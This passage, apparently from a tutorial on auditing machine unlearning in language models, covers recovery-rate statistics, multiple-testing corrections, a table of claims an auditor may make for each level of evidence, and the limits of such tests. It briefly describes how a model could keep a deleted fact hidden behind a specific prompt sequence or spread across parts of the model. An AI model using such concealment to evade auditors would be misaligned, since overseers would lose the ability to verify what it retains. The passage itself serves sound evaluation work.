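The auditor can also estimate how many of the deleted facts this test can recover without guessing. If the test always recovers $s$ of them and guessing succeeds on 15% of the others, then $s + 0.15(200 - s) = 76$, which gives $s \approx 54$. The other 146 may be gone, or a different test may be needed to recover them.

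Now suppose that the auditor recovers none of the 200 deleted facts. The true recovery rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a run of 200 failures would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1.5\%$$

This bound applies only to these prompts, 20 guesses and facts like the ones in the sample. Relearning might still recover half of them.

Zero recoveries would also be suspicious, because guessing alone should recover about 30 of the 200 from a model that had truly lost them.

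The ideal result is therefore about 30 in each group. Even then, the margin of error on the difference is 7 percentage points, so the auditor couldn't claim that the groups match to within 5 percentage points. Supporting that claim would take about 390 facts in each group.

Running several tests also raises the chance of wrongly finding an excess. If seven independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. Requiring stronger evidence from each test, so that its false-alarm rate is about 0.7%, keeps the total near 5%.

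These calculations need many facts. If a developer has deleted only one home address, the auditor can try to recover it, but failing to do so doesn't establish a recovery rate. The best available evidence would be an audit of many other addresses that the developer deleted from the same model in the same way.

### What the auditor may write

Each row applies only if the model has also passed the tests in the rows above it. "No better" means within the margin the auditor set beforehand.

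| Result | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The usual prompt no longer gets the old answer | "The model no longer says it when asked this way." |
| The same holds when someone loads only the saved file | "The change is saved in the weights." |
| Rephrasing, other formats and other languages do no better than on never-known facts | "We could not get it by prompting, beyond what guessing would give." |
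| The logit lens and new probes do no better than on the controls, with and without the edited layer | "We found no trace of it in the internal states we read." |
| The fact doesn't return after compression or unrelated training, and takes as long to relearn as a new one | "It stayed out of reach after the changes we tried." |
| Every result, including connected facts and wrong answers, matches a model never trained on the fact | "In these tests, the model behaves like a model that never learned it." |

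If deleted facts are recovered more often than facts the model never knew, the auditor can report that the edit made the deleted facts harder to retrieve but did not remove all of them. Calling them "suppressed" requires evidence that the answer appears inside the model and is then overridden, and calling them "relocated" requires evidence that some route to them still works.

The last row should always name the tests, because two models can give the same answers while storing different knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a model that knew some material to match the outputs of one that had never seen it. The two models then gave nearly identical outputs, even on that material. But when the researchers trained both models on it, the first learned it significantly faster.

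No finite set of tests can support the stronger wording "the fact is gone", because an auditor can try only some of the possible prompts and ways of reading the weights. Suppose a model gave the Space Needle's city only after one particular sequence of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an auditor would have about $10^{94}$ sequences to try. ROME is very unlikely to produce such a model, but passing the tests doesn't rule it out. Deeb and Roger describe a more plausible gap in their own test. If a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of the facts may not reveal the others.

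Their definition of removal, which compares the weights that different answers would produce, is also hard to apply. An auditor has only one set of weights, from a world where the Space Needle is in Seattle, and can't compare it with weights from worlds where the tower is elsewhere. With planted facts, researchers can train many copies of a model with different random answers, apply the same edit to each, and try to predict the answer from the edited weights. Predicting it more often than chance shows that the edit left information behind, but failing to do so doesn't prove removal, because a better prediction method might still succeed.
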